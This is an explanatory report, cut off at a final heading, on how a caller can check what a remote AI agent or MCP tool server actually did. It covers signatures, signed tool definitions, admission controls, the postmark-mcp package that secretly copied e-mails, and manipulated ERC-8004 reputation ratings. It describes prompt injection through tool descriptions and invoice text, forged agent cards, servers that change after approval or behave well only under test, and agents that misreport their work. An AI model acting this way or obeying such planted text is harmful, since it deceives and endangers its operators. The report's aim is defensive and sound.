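# Verifying what a remote agent or tool server actually did

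## What a caller can see of a remote agent, and what it may need to prove

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out through software tools, such as a database query or an e-mail service. An agent may call a tool server, a program that offers functions over a network and is often run by a third party, or it may hand a whole job to another company's agent. Either way, the calling agent usually gets back a short message about what the other side did. The calling agent and its operator (the person or organisation answerable for it) cannot look into the systems where the work took place, so they need other evidence to check the message.

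Two open standards define the format of these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers messages between AI applications and tool servers, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop that uses both. Its inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP, and when a product runs low, an order agent contacts outside agents through A2A. MCP has spread widely. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits when it released the revision of 28 July 2026.

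Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks another firm's bookkeeping agent to check 200 invoices against a supplier register and e-mail one payment notice. The bookkeeping agent replies, "done, 3 mismatches". This may be accurate, but the purchasing agent would have received the same reply if the bookkeeping agent had checked 20 invoices and guessed the rest, or had checked all 200 and never sent the e-mail.

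### The path of a call

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that runs the agent and enforces its permissions, a client inside the host talks to exactly one server, and the server offers the tools. Host and client sit on the caller's side. If the bookkeeping firm offered its service as an MCP tool, the job would go roughly like this:

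1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, usually a description, and a schema (a formal template) for the inputs; some also have a schema for the outputs. The caller sees the whole list, though everything in it comes from the server's side.
2. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and writes the arguments, here the 200 invoices and the address for the notice. This happens on the caller's side, where the host can show the arguments to a person and log them.
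3. The client sends the request, with an ID, over the network. The caller knows exactly which bytes left, and an encrypted web connection also confirms which domain name they went to.
4. The server runs its own code and may call further services. The bookkeeping agent might send the invoice text to a model provider, look suppliers up in a register on the web and pass the notice to an e-mail company. The caller sees none of this, and may never learn that other companies took part.
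5. The server returns a result with the same ID. It contains text or structured data, and sometimes a flag that marks an error. The caller sees all of it.
6. The client gives the result to the model, which tells its operator what happened. The caller's side has both the raw result and the model's version of it.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the server's part of a tool call as ⟨d, x⟩ → (y, τ). Here d is the tool's description, x the arguments, y the reply, and τ (tau) the "execution trajectory", meaning what the server actually did, such as the services it called and the files it changed. The client receives y, but τ stays on the server's side unless someone sets up explicit auditing. The server also supplies d, so a caller that compares the reply with the tool's description is comparing two statements from the same source. A dishonest server can make them agree even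 if it did something else.

In the same paper's tests of six language models and 76 malicious MCP servers, agents without a defence withstood only about 10% of the attacks on average, which suggests that they take a lot on trust. The threat model assumes that the servers run on the caller's own machines, where added monitoring can record τ. A caller can't add that monitoring when another company hosts the server, so the problem there is, if anything, harder.

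### What MCP and A2A specify

A reply can fully comply with MCP and still be false, because the protocol governs the form of messages. Under the July revision, every result must carry a type. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines the type "complete" as meaning that the request completed successfully. The server fills in that field itself, and if an older server omits it, the client must treat the result as complete. The error flag has the same weakness, since it depends on the server's code to detect and report a failure.

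An output schema also lets the client check a result's structure and data types. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that publishes a schema must send results that fit it, and the client should check that they do. If the schema requires a whole number of mismatches, 3 passes, but 0 or 40 would too, so the check doesn't show whether the count is correct.

MCP does not establish a server's identity either. A server should give its name and version with each result, but *Discovery* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this information as self-reported and unverified, and advises clients not to rely on it for security decisions. Tools can also carry annotations, for instance that a tool only reads data or that calling it twice does no harm. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol team (2026) called all of these annotations hints, which clients must treat as untrusted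 unless they trust the server. In April, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judged in *AI Identity* that MCP leaves identity out of scope by design. MCP's July revision has since tightened the rules for logging in, but the server's name is still self-reported.

Some of the July changes to the Model Context Protocol affect the evidence a caller has. *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to resend a request as a new one with a new ID if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The client cannot tell from the broken connection how far the first attempt got. The bookkeeping firm may already have e-mailed the payment notice, in which case the second attempt could produce another. The revision also deprecates the feature servers used to send log messages to clients, and points developers to OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. A request can carry an OpenTelemetry trace identifier,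 which would let the two firms match entries in their logs. That helps only if the bookkeeping firm keeps such logs and shares them, and even then the logs are the firm's own account of what it did.

A2A goes further and assumes the other agent is opaque. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, the caller gets a card, a task ID and the task's states. The card is a file in which the remote agent's operator describes the agent, its skills and its address. A task moves through states such as "submitted" and "working" until it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Its output arrives in objects called artifacts.

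In the invoice case, the purchasing agent would see a task marked "completed" and an artifact containing "done, 3 mismatches". The bookkeeping agent sets that state. It also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so the caller can't treat the history as a full record.

In A2A, Agent Cards may carry digital signatures, which protect an agent's description of itself from tampering. A2A has no standard equivalent for the agent's work, because Artifacts have no signature field in either the specification or *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for the same data types. Both protocols leave room for custom metadata, where two firms could agree to put a receipt (a signed record of a single call).

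There is a reasonable case for building protocols this way. A bookkeeping firm handles other clients' accounts and will not open its systems to every caller, and probably few firms would adopt a standard that required such access. But proof of what the agent did then has to come from somewhere other than the protocol.

### Five questions about a reply

Before relying on "done, 3 mismatches", the purchasing agent's operator might want to know five separate things:

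1. Who answered? The reply may come from the bookkeeping firm's agent or from someone using its name.
2. What software ran? The firm may advertise one model or program and run a cheaper one. Attestation, a signed statement about which software a machine loaded, addresses this question.
3. What did each side send and receive? The purchasing company may say it sent 200 invoices, and the bookkeeping firm may say it received 190.
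4. Did the remote party (the agent or server at the other end, together with whoever runs it) compute the result correctly? Given these invoices and this register, there either are three mismatches or there aren't.
5. Did the claimed effect happen? The payment notice either went out or it did not.

Evidence about one of these seldom establishes another. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Similarly, an agent can run the right program on an outdated register, or count the mismatches correctly but never send the e-mail.

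The last two questions also call for different kinds of work. Anyone who has the invoices and the register can repeat the comparison and see whether the answer is 3. They cannot find out by recomputing whether an e-mail went out yesterday, so someone has to check for the effect itself, for instance in the recipient's mailbox. The fifth question covers only the effect that the remote party claims. It is harder to establish whether that party also did something it never mentioned, such as copying the invoices to another company, because the caller does not know where to look.

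How much of this a caller needs to prove depends on the stakes and on who needs convincing. An operator deciding whether to use the bookkeeping firm again can often rely on its own logs and a few spot checks. If it wants its money back, it has to persuade someone who trusts neither side and will reasonably ask whether the operator edited those logs.

### Error, negligence, deceit and misreporting

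Suppose the bookkeeping agent replied "done, 3 mismatches" when the true number was five. The agent may have made an honest error, misreading two blurred totals despite reasonable care. The firm may have been negligent, for example by never updating its copy of the register or by using software that counted every failed lookup as a match. Or the firm may have deceived its customer by checking a sample and reporting on the whole batch. The reply is the same in each case, and repeating the comparison would show that the number is wrong but not why. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs evidence about the process (how many lookups the agent made, and against which version of the register) or a pattern over many jobs.

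An outsider can also cause an agent to give a false reply. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes an attacker who plants a malicious document in a company's knowledge base, after which the model "honestly but mistakenly" believes that it may delete a database. Similarly, hidden text in one of the 200 invoices could instruct the bookkeeping agent to count that supplier as a match. The reply would then be false even though the bookkeeping firm did not intend to deceive. Whether the firm was negligent would depend on its precautions.

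The error may also be on the caller's side. If the bookkeeping agent correctly reports three mismatches and the purchasing agent then tells its operator that all the invoices matched, the remote party did nothing wrong. The same is true if the purchasing agent attaches 180 invoices but reports sending 200. These cases are much easier to check because the caller has the evidence. The Model Context Protocol advises clients to log tool usage for audit purposes. Here the log has to come from the client software, which handles the actual request and reply, and not from the model, whose account is in doubt. By comparing the log with the model's account, the operator can rule out misreporting by its own agent before blaming the remote party.

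### Hashes, digital signatures and nonces

Most of the stronger evidence about remote work rests on three cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single digit in one invoice produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The purchasing company can therefore record the hash of the invoice bundle on the day it is sent, and later show that a given bundle is the same one. Both sides need to hash exactly the same bytes, but software can write the same structured data with different field order or spacing. For A2A's Agent Cards, the Agentic AI Foundation describes how the signer first puts the card into a standard form with fixed rules for field order and spacing.

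A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the data changes after signing, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the data was signed with a particular key, but showing that the key belongs to a particular firm takes separate evidence.

A nonce is a fresh random value that the checker sends with its request and that the other side must include in what it signs. Without one, the bookkeeping agent could answer today's request with a signed reply from last month. The ID on an MCP request isn't enough, because it only has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client may count 1, 2, 3.

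Together they work as follows. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining pieces of data end to end. The purchasing agent sends its request with a nonce n, and the bookkeeping agent returns its reply with the signature

σ = Sign(private key, H(request) ‖ H(reply) ‖ n).

The purchasing agent's software recomputes both hashes from its own copies, confirms that n is the value it just sent, and checks σ with the public key. If all these checks pass, the holder of that key signed this reply to this request after receiving the nonce. This answers the third question, about what each side sent and received, and partly answers the first, about who answered. It doesn't help with the other three, because a bookkeeping agent that never opened the invoices could still produce a valid signature on "done, 3 mismatches".

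## Deciding whether to connect: identity, signed tool definitions and certification

Checking the signature on "done, 3 mismatches" only helps if the purchasing company knows whose key made it, which it has to establish before the first call. It will probably also want to know what the bookkeeping firm says its tools do, and whether anyone it trusts has examined them. These checks come before the work, so they can't show that the firm compared 200 invoices. But they can keep the purchasing agent from sending the invoices to an impostor, or to a tool whose description has changed since someone approved it.

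### Who is at the other end

Every encrypted web connection includes an identity check. The server presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust for this purpose) binds a domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The A2A Protocol specification requires encryption in production and advises clients to validate the certificate. This check stops someone who intercepts the connection from posing as bookkeeper.example. But a fraudster can register bookkeeper-online.example and get a valid certificate for that name, a limitation Metere (2026) notes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, a proposal for approving MCP servers.

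The official MCP registry, a central list of public tool servers that is still in preview, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a domain. Under its rules for publishers, a name such as io.github.alice/weather-server requires a login to Alice's GitHub account, and a name that begins with com.example requires control of example.com. To prove control of a domain, the publisher creates a key pair and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records (its public address settings) or in a file at a fixed address on its website, then signs a timestamp with the private key when it logs in. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name, so an ordinary member can't overwrite its servers.

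The registry stores only a description of each server and a pointer to its code or web address. According to MCP Registry's *Package Types*, a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, must also contain the server's registry name, which stops people from listing someone else's package as their own. These ownership checks have had flaws. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026), the registry accepted container packages without any proof of ownership whenever the outside service it consulted limited the registry's requests.

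Even when it works, the check covers only the name. The MCP Registry leaves code scanning to package libraries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data, and under its moderation policy, users should assume little or no moderation. Publishers can't edit a version's entry after they publish it, but the service at a listed web address can still change. A name tied to a domain is usually more informative to a business than one tied to a GitHub account, because the business can compare the domain with the one on its contract.

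A2A has no standard registry, and its main identity evidence beyond the certificate is the signed Agent Card. The signature binds the card's contents, including the agent's address, skills and login requirements, to a key. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send their work. A client can detect the change from the signature if it already knows which key to expect. But the card may also give a web address for the public key, and a client that fetches the key from that address would accept a forgery signed with the forger's own key. Clients can avoid this by keeping a store of trusted keys, which the specification allows.

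Signing remains optional in A2A. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, this framework for building agents has separate settings for signing and verifying cards, and a developer has to turn on each one. Ghumare stresses that a valid signature establishes the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

### Signed and versioned tool definitions

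Once it knows who runs the server, the purchasing agent reads the list of tools, and its model acts on their descriptions, which can mislead it directly. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers, in which attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against the older model o1-mini 72.8% of the time. MCP also lets a server replace harmless descriptions after they have been approved, and many clients don't compare the new list with the old one.

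Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed a fix for both impersonation and later changes. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the tool's provider signs the whole definition: the name, the description, the formal templates for input and output, the version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client gets the provider's public key separately, for instance from a trusted key registry. When it first meets a tool, it verifies the signature and asks the user to approve the tool. It then stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition. On later encounters it verifies the signature again and compares the new definition with the stored one:

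- If the version and the hash are both the same, it carries on without asking.
- If the version is the same but the hash differs, it logs possible tampering and asks for approval again.
- If the version is newer, it asks for approval of the new version.
- If the version is older, it logs a warning, and the client's own policy decides whether to allow the tool.

Suppose the bookkeeping tool took invoices and asked for permission to read the supplier register. The hash changes if the firm later adds an input field for bank details, asks for access to the customer's mailbox, or if someone edits the description to tell the model to attach more files than the job needs. The warning about older versions matters because a server could go back to a release with a known security hole.

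Changing only a tool's code leaves the hash of its definition unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", whose provider keeps the label "v1.0" but alters the server's code so that the tool also uploads financial documents. The definition could stay identical, and ETDI would then not detect the change. They partly address this by including a hash of the backend's API contract, a formal description of the requests that the underlying service accepts. This catches some changes to the interface, but the provider supplies this hash too, and a tool can copy files to an outsider without any change to its interface.

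So ETDI seems to protect well against altered definitions but not against altered behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues published prototype code but no trials against attacks. They also acknowledge that repeated requests for approval need careful design. If a provider updated its tool every week, users would get a prompt every week and might approve it without reading it. A version of the scheme built on OAuth, a common standard for granting access, adds an outside identity provider that vouches for each tool version and can withdraw its credentials.

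### Admission by an approving authority

ETDI leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt, which is awkward for a company with hundreds of employees and rules about customer data. Metere's proposal gives the decision to an authority the company chooses in advance. Metere works for Enclawed, which includes the mechanism in its agent software.

The central document is a clearance assertion, a small signed file that a server publishes at a fixed web address. It names the server, its publisher and its version, and states the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle. The classes have ranks. In the default scheme "public" is 0, "internal" 1, "confidential" 2 and "restricted" 3, with two higher levels above those. A server cleared to level *s* may take part in a job that requires level *r* only if

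rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*).

The caller's software holds a list of trusted signers, with the levels that each may vouch for, and can lock the list at start-up. Before it admits a server, it goes through these checks in order and refuses at the first failure:

1. The file is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It carries a signature and identifies the signer's key.
3. The key is on the trusted list.
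4. The key has not expired.
5. The signer may vouch for the level that the file claims.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The level is high enough for the job.
8. If the file names the domains it applies to, the server's domain is one of them.

Suppose the purchasing company classes its invoices as confidential and trusts an outside auditor to approve servers up to that level. The software would refuse a bookkeeping server that the auditor had cleared only for internal data. It would also refuse one that the same auditor had cleared for "restricted" data, because that is above the level the auditor can approve. The last check, on the server's domain, matters because anyone can copy a signed file. Metere added it after adversarial tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version. But the list of domains is still optional, and an assertion without one isn't tied to any site.

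The company also keeps a list of allowed tools for each admitted server, and the software blocks calls to any other tool before they leave the caller's side. In Metere's main example, an agent may read labels, search messages and create drafts through Google's Gmail server. If hidden text in an e-mail causes the model to call a tool named "delete_everything", the software blocks the call even if the server offers that tool. This guards mostly against a manipulated calling agent. A dishonest server could still do harm through the tools on the list.

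An audit log records which connections the caller admitted, refused or flagged, and which tools it refused. A chain of hashes links the entries, so an auditor can detect removed or backdated entries. The purchasing company could use the log to show that it approved the bookkeeping server in March and whose key was used to vouch for it. The log records only the caller's own decisions, so it isn't evidence of what the server did after admission.

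To test the checks, Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 distinct variations on tool names and 14,378 distinct forged assertions. The software refused every one. The design already implied this result, because the software compares tool names exactly and the attacking model had no trusted signing key. The tests therefore mainly show that the code follows the design.

Adoption is a bigger problem. Google publishes no clearance assertion for its Gmail server, so in the example the caller's side vouches for the remote server, using a description of the connection that Enclawed itself signed. Metere wants the MCP maintainers to adopt the format but leaves submitting it to them for later. Future work also includes separate clearance levels for individual tools, expiry dates for individual assertions and a quick way to revoke a compromised signer's key. Detecting changes to a server's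 tools after admission requires a separate monitor, which could use comparisons like ETDI's.

### Reviews and certification

A signature approving a server is only as reliable as the examination behind it. Anyone relying on it needs to know who examined the server, against which criteria, how recently, and whether they examined the service now running or a copy of the code the developer submitted.

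Stacklok's *Inside Dockyard* describes how the software company reviews submitted code for MCP servers, packages the servers into containers (self-contained bundles of software) and scans them with Cisco AI Defense. Each server's file fixes an exact version, names the source repository and lists any scanner findings that reviewers accepted, with their reasons. A caller who runs the container gets the version that Stacklok scanned, but the same developer's hosted service may be running something else.

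PolicyLayer, which says its registry covers 32,000 servers, checks npm for new versions every ten minutes and two other code sites every hour, and scans again when it finds one. It also connects to live remote servers every hour, without logging in, to see whether the tools on offer or the login requirements have changed. It grades each server on the tools it offers and who can reach them. The hourly connections would reveal a new "delete invoices" tool, but not a change in what an existing tool does with the invoices.

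JFrog, which sells tools for managing software packages, offers companies an internal registry. According to JFrog's *Security and Validation*, a company chooses which servers a project may use and which tools on each server, and the registry validates custom servers when the company adds them. These controls resemble Metere's list of allowed tools more than an audit of the server.

All three descriptions come from the vendors, who also decide what counts as a pass. For an independent certificate, an outside auditor would test against criteria published by someone else. Such criteria exist for part of the problem. Metere points to the US government's control catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, which calls for minimal access rights, control over the flow of sensitive data and records of access decisions. But Metere uses it to judge the organisation that deploys the agent, so the purchasing company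 could satisfy every control and still connect to a bookkeeping firm that guesses its results.

### What studies of MCP servers have found

Acharya and Gupta summarise a survey by Stein that followed 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories from November 2024 to February 2026. The share of tools that can change something outside the conversation, for instance by sending a message or editing a file, rose from 27% to 65%, so false descriptions can now do more damage. But the survey classified tools by purpose, so these figures don't show how many behave differently from their descriptions.

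Zhou and colleagues tested for that mismatch directly in their work on MCPShield. Before an agent uses a server, their system invents calls with made-up data and has a language model judge each result against the tool's description. If the system makes *N* such calls across all the server's tools, the server's score is

*S* = (number of calls judged malicious or inconsistent) / *N*.

The system rejects the server if *S* exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise the model reviews all the results again before deciding. The full defence also isolates the tool while it runs and reviews its behaviour afterwards. With the full defence, Zhou and colleagues raised the average share of attacks that agents withstood from about 10% to 95%. Against servers that turned malicious after initially behaving well, defended agents withstood between 79% and 98% of attacks on average, depending on the model, while undefended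 agents withstood none.

All 76 test servers were built to be malicious, so the results don't show how common malicious servers are among public ones. The purchasing company would also learn less from test calls to a server that the bookkeeping firm hosts itself, because it would see only the replies. A dishonest firm might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences, including ETDI, with a list of 23 kinds of attack, and no defence covered more than 34% of the list. This figure reflects which attacks each defence was meant to address, not how often it stopped them in trials. They also examined three security benchmarks and found that none fully tested for changes after approval. This gap matters because the best-known real case involved such a change.

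### The mail package of September 2025

Postmark, a service that companies use to send e-mail from their software, offers an official MCP server. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that an independent developer copied the genuine code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, secretly copied every e-mail to an outsider. The change took one line of code, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*.

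The security company Koi discovered it. Koi says that an automated system flagged changes in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16, and that researchers then found the server was copying password resets, invoices and internal memos to the developer. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, which is not a count of victims. It published its findings on 25 September, and a public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed the next day, giving the same version and method. The developer later deleted the package from npm, which stopped new downloads but left installed copies in place.

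ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September. If that is right, the fifteen clean versions all appeared within about two days, which is a shorter track record than their number suggests. Ratings from past users would presumably still have been good.

The checks in this section would have done quite differently against it:

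- **Domain certificates** would not have helped. Users installed the package on their own machines, and a certificate for npm's website shows only that the download came from npm.
- **The registry's name check** could have kept users away from the start, if they had insisted on a name tied to Postmark's own domain. It would not have revealed the update. The developer controlled the package throughout, so version 1.0.16 would have passed the ownership check just as version 1.0.15 would.
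- **ETDI** would have rejected every version if the client demanded Postmark's key. If the user had accepted the developer's key, the new version number might have triggered a request for approval. But the extra line was in the code, so the definition on screen would probably have looked the same as before.
- **Attested admission** might have stopped the package if the person approving it had noticed that Postmark didn't publish it. After approval, the list of allowed tools would have let the e-mails through, because sending e-mail was the tool's legitimate job.
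- **A scan of each new version** had the best chance, and Koi's system did find the change this way. Users who stayed on an earlier version would not have received the extra line at all.
- **Test calls in an isolated environment** could also have worked. The hidden recipient would have appeared in the request that the tool sent to Postmark, although the judging model would still have had to recognise it as suspicious.

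Signed A2A cards don't apply because the package was an MCP server. The two checks most likely to catch the update both required the code to be on a machine that the user or a researcher controlled. If the developer had offered the same tool as a hosted service, the extra line of code would have been on the developer's own server, where users could neither scan it nor refuse the update. They would have needed proof of which software that server was running, or some other sign that their e-mails were also going to an unintended recipient.

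## Judging a server by its reputation score

A caller can't scan code that runs on someone else's server, but it can check the server's reputation score, which combines earlier customers' ratings into one number. A company buying a bookkeeping agent's services can read the score before sending any invoices, and an agent with 300 good ratings looks safer to the company than one with none.

A reputation score can only reflect what the raters noticed. A customer may find out that a payment notice never arrived and complain, but one who got "done, 3 mismatches" from an agent that checked only 20 of 200 invoices probably won't notice the problem and may leave full marks. Ratings also describe past behavior, and the rogue mail package of September 2025 worked properly for fifteen versions. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), a draft internet standard, similarly distinguishes a track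 record, which shows whether an agent has behaved well, from attestation, which shows whether the approved code is running now.

Some evidence from ordinary online markets suggests that buyers care about track records. RNWY, a website that publishes trust scores for agents, cites peer-reviewed research in which eBay buyers paid 8% more when buying from established accounts than from new ones. This doesn't show that the established sellers served them better, and the premium gives sellers a reason to fake a history. eBay also has advantages that an open market for agents lacks. One company can close accounts, and buyers can usually see whether the goods arrived broken.

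Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, set out four conditions that a score must meet before a caller can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest raters can't move the score wherever they like.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that someone can verify.
- Faking the score costs more than the faker stands to gain.

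They then checked whether the public ratings collected under one standard, ERC-8004, meet these conditions.

### ERC-8004 and its three registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and whose old entries nobody can delete. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025 as an addition to A2A, for agents whose operators have no prior relationship. According to Singh (2026), its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and anyone can use it without a central operator's permission. The standard defines three registries:

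- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number, an owner and a link to a registration file. In the file, the owner describes the agent and lists its services, such as an MCP or A2A address.
- **Reputation.** Each rating has a number, up to two free-form tags that say what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with further evidence, such as a proof of payment.
- **Validation.** This registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by someone who ran the job again. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main networks up to 13 May 2026.

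The rules on who may rate an agent have loosened. In the first draft, an agent authorised its customer to leave feedback when it accepted the task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept a signed authorisation but warned that it only partly prevented abuse through Sybil identities (multiple accounts that one party controls but presents as independent). The deployed registry requires no authorisation. It rejects ratings from an agent's owner and authorised operators, but it identifies them only by account address, so they can still rate the agent from other accounts.

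The problem is much older than AI agents. RNWY traces it to a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft, who showed that a system can't rule out Sybil identities without a trusted central authority.

### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch on each chain until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

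| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without declared evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
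| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and 446 batch transactions accounted for nearly half of the agents on that chain. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but about 49,000 of them shared one template description. The shares of 3%, 4% and 15% count agents whose file lists a service, whether or not the service responds, so the share that works may be lower.

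Some of this has innocent explanations. An owner may want to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, and some platforms register agents on behalf of their users. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses. But a caller can't treat registration as a sign that an agent exists. Few ratings seem to come from other agents, too. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis, found that ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback and that agents rarely dealt with one another.

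### Mixed scales and fragile averages

The registry stores very different quantities in the same number field. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests tags for a quality rating out of 100, a response time in milliseconds and cumulative revenue in dollars, among others. If the bookkeeping agent has one entry of 90 for quality and one of 560 for response time, their average is 325, which measures neither quality nor response time.

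A user can ask for the ratings under a single tag, but raters don't always use a tag the same way. Xiong and colleagues found 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", with a median of 4 and a maximum of 100. Some raters had apparently marked out of 5 and others out of 100.

The registry's own summary function returns the mean, which one odd entry can distort badly. Suppose five customers rate the bookkeeping agent 88, 90, 91, 92 and 94. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 91. Now a sixth customer misunderstands the form and enters the $5,000 it spent:

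| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88, 90, 91, 92, 94 | 91 | 91 |
| The same five and 0 | 75.8 | 90.5 |
| The same five and 5,000 | 909.2 | 91.5 |

The median barely moves, and false entries would have to make up about half of the total before they could shift it to any value. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would deal with the rating of 5,000, but the rating of 0 would still lower the agent's mean by 15 points.

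A median would help less in these registries than in the example. Rated agents on Ethereum had two ratings each on average, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean. On BSC and Base, more than nine in ten ratings came from reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as coordinated. If the flags are right, the median rating there will usually come from a coordinated reviewer.

Faking a rating is also cheap. A rater pays only the network's transaction fee, and the median fee per rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues took 90 out of 100 as a threshold for trust and calculated that one extra rating could raise the median agent's score above it. Among agents on Base with payments they could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the Base fee. These sums are tiny, and the study did not measure whether anyone had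 lost money by relying on a false score.

### Ratings without evidence

Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each chain had no declared evidence of an interaction, meaning neither a proof of payment nor a reference to an A2A task or MCP tool. The standard makes this evidence optional, so a rating without it isn't necessarily false.

Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked for the payments themselves. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers, who wrote 94.9% of the ratings, had never sent a payment of the kind used by x402, a protocol through which software pays for web services, usually in the digital dollar USDC. A customer who paid by card or used a free agent wouldn't have sent such a payment either, so the result shows that nearly all of these ratings are impossible for outsiders to verify, not that the raters made them up.

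Even declared evidence proves little, because the registry never checks it. On Base, 669 ratings came with a payment identifier, and every identifier matched a real payment. But 668 of those payments went into one shared escrow account, and the ledger doesn't show which agent the customer was hiring. A receipt that the agent signed for a particular call would be better evidence.

### Reviewers with a common source of funds

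Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be working together by tracing who first funded their accounts. A new account normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows who sent it first. The researchers followed these first payments back to their origin and grouped reviewers who shared one. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group. The method also links reviewers on two different chains if the same account first funded them. It leaves out funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which the study treats as shared infrastructure.

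This method could flag people who have never met as a coordinated group. Many newcomers buy their first currency from an exchange, and two strangers who withdraw from the same exchange may well have the same first funder. Exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts, so leaving out smart contracts would not remove them. The method would also flag employees whose accounts were funded by their company. Xiong and colleagues describe no step for excluding exchange accounts and give no false-positive rate. The method also misses a party that funds its accounts from unrelated sources.

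On Base, the study's method flagged 92.6% of the ratings that carried a proof of payment, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Coordinated groups may have paid for real jobs, or the method may have flagged genuine customers who had all received their first funds through the same platform.

How the flagged reviewers behaved is stronger evidence, and it differs by chain:

- **On BSC**, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings there. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of cases and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Strangers who happened to use the same exchange would not do this.
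- **On Base**, one operator funded 80 accounts through a single contract. Each account gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. This looks just as automated, but it covers under 1% of the ratings on Base.
- **On Ethereum**, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

Xiong and colleagues report repeated scores and tags in the largest groups generally. Still, the BSC result seems the most reliable of the three, because one group with very regular behaviour accounts for so much of it. The figures for Base and Ethereum depend more on the funding method, and an exchange could inflate them.

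For agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median change in score was −11 points on Ethereum, +9.1 on BSC and almost zero on Base, so the flagged reviewers were not simply praising everyone. Ethereum's pattern is the most worrying for a caller. Of its rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, which are the ones a caller would consider, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers.

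### Filtering the ratings

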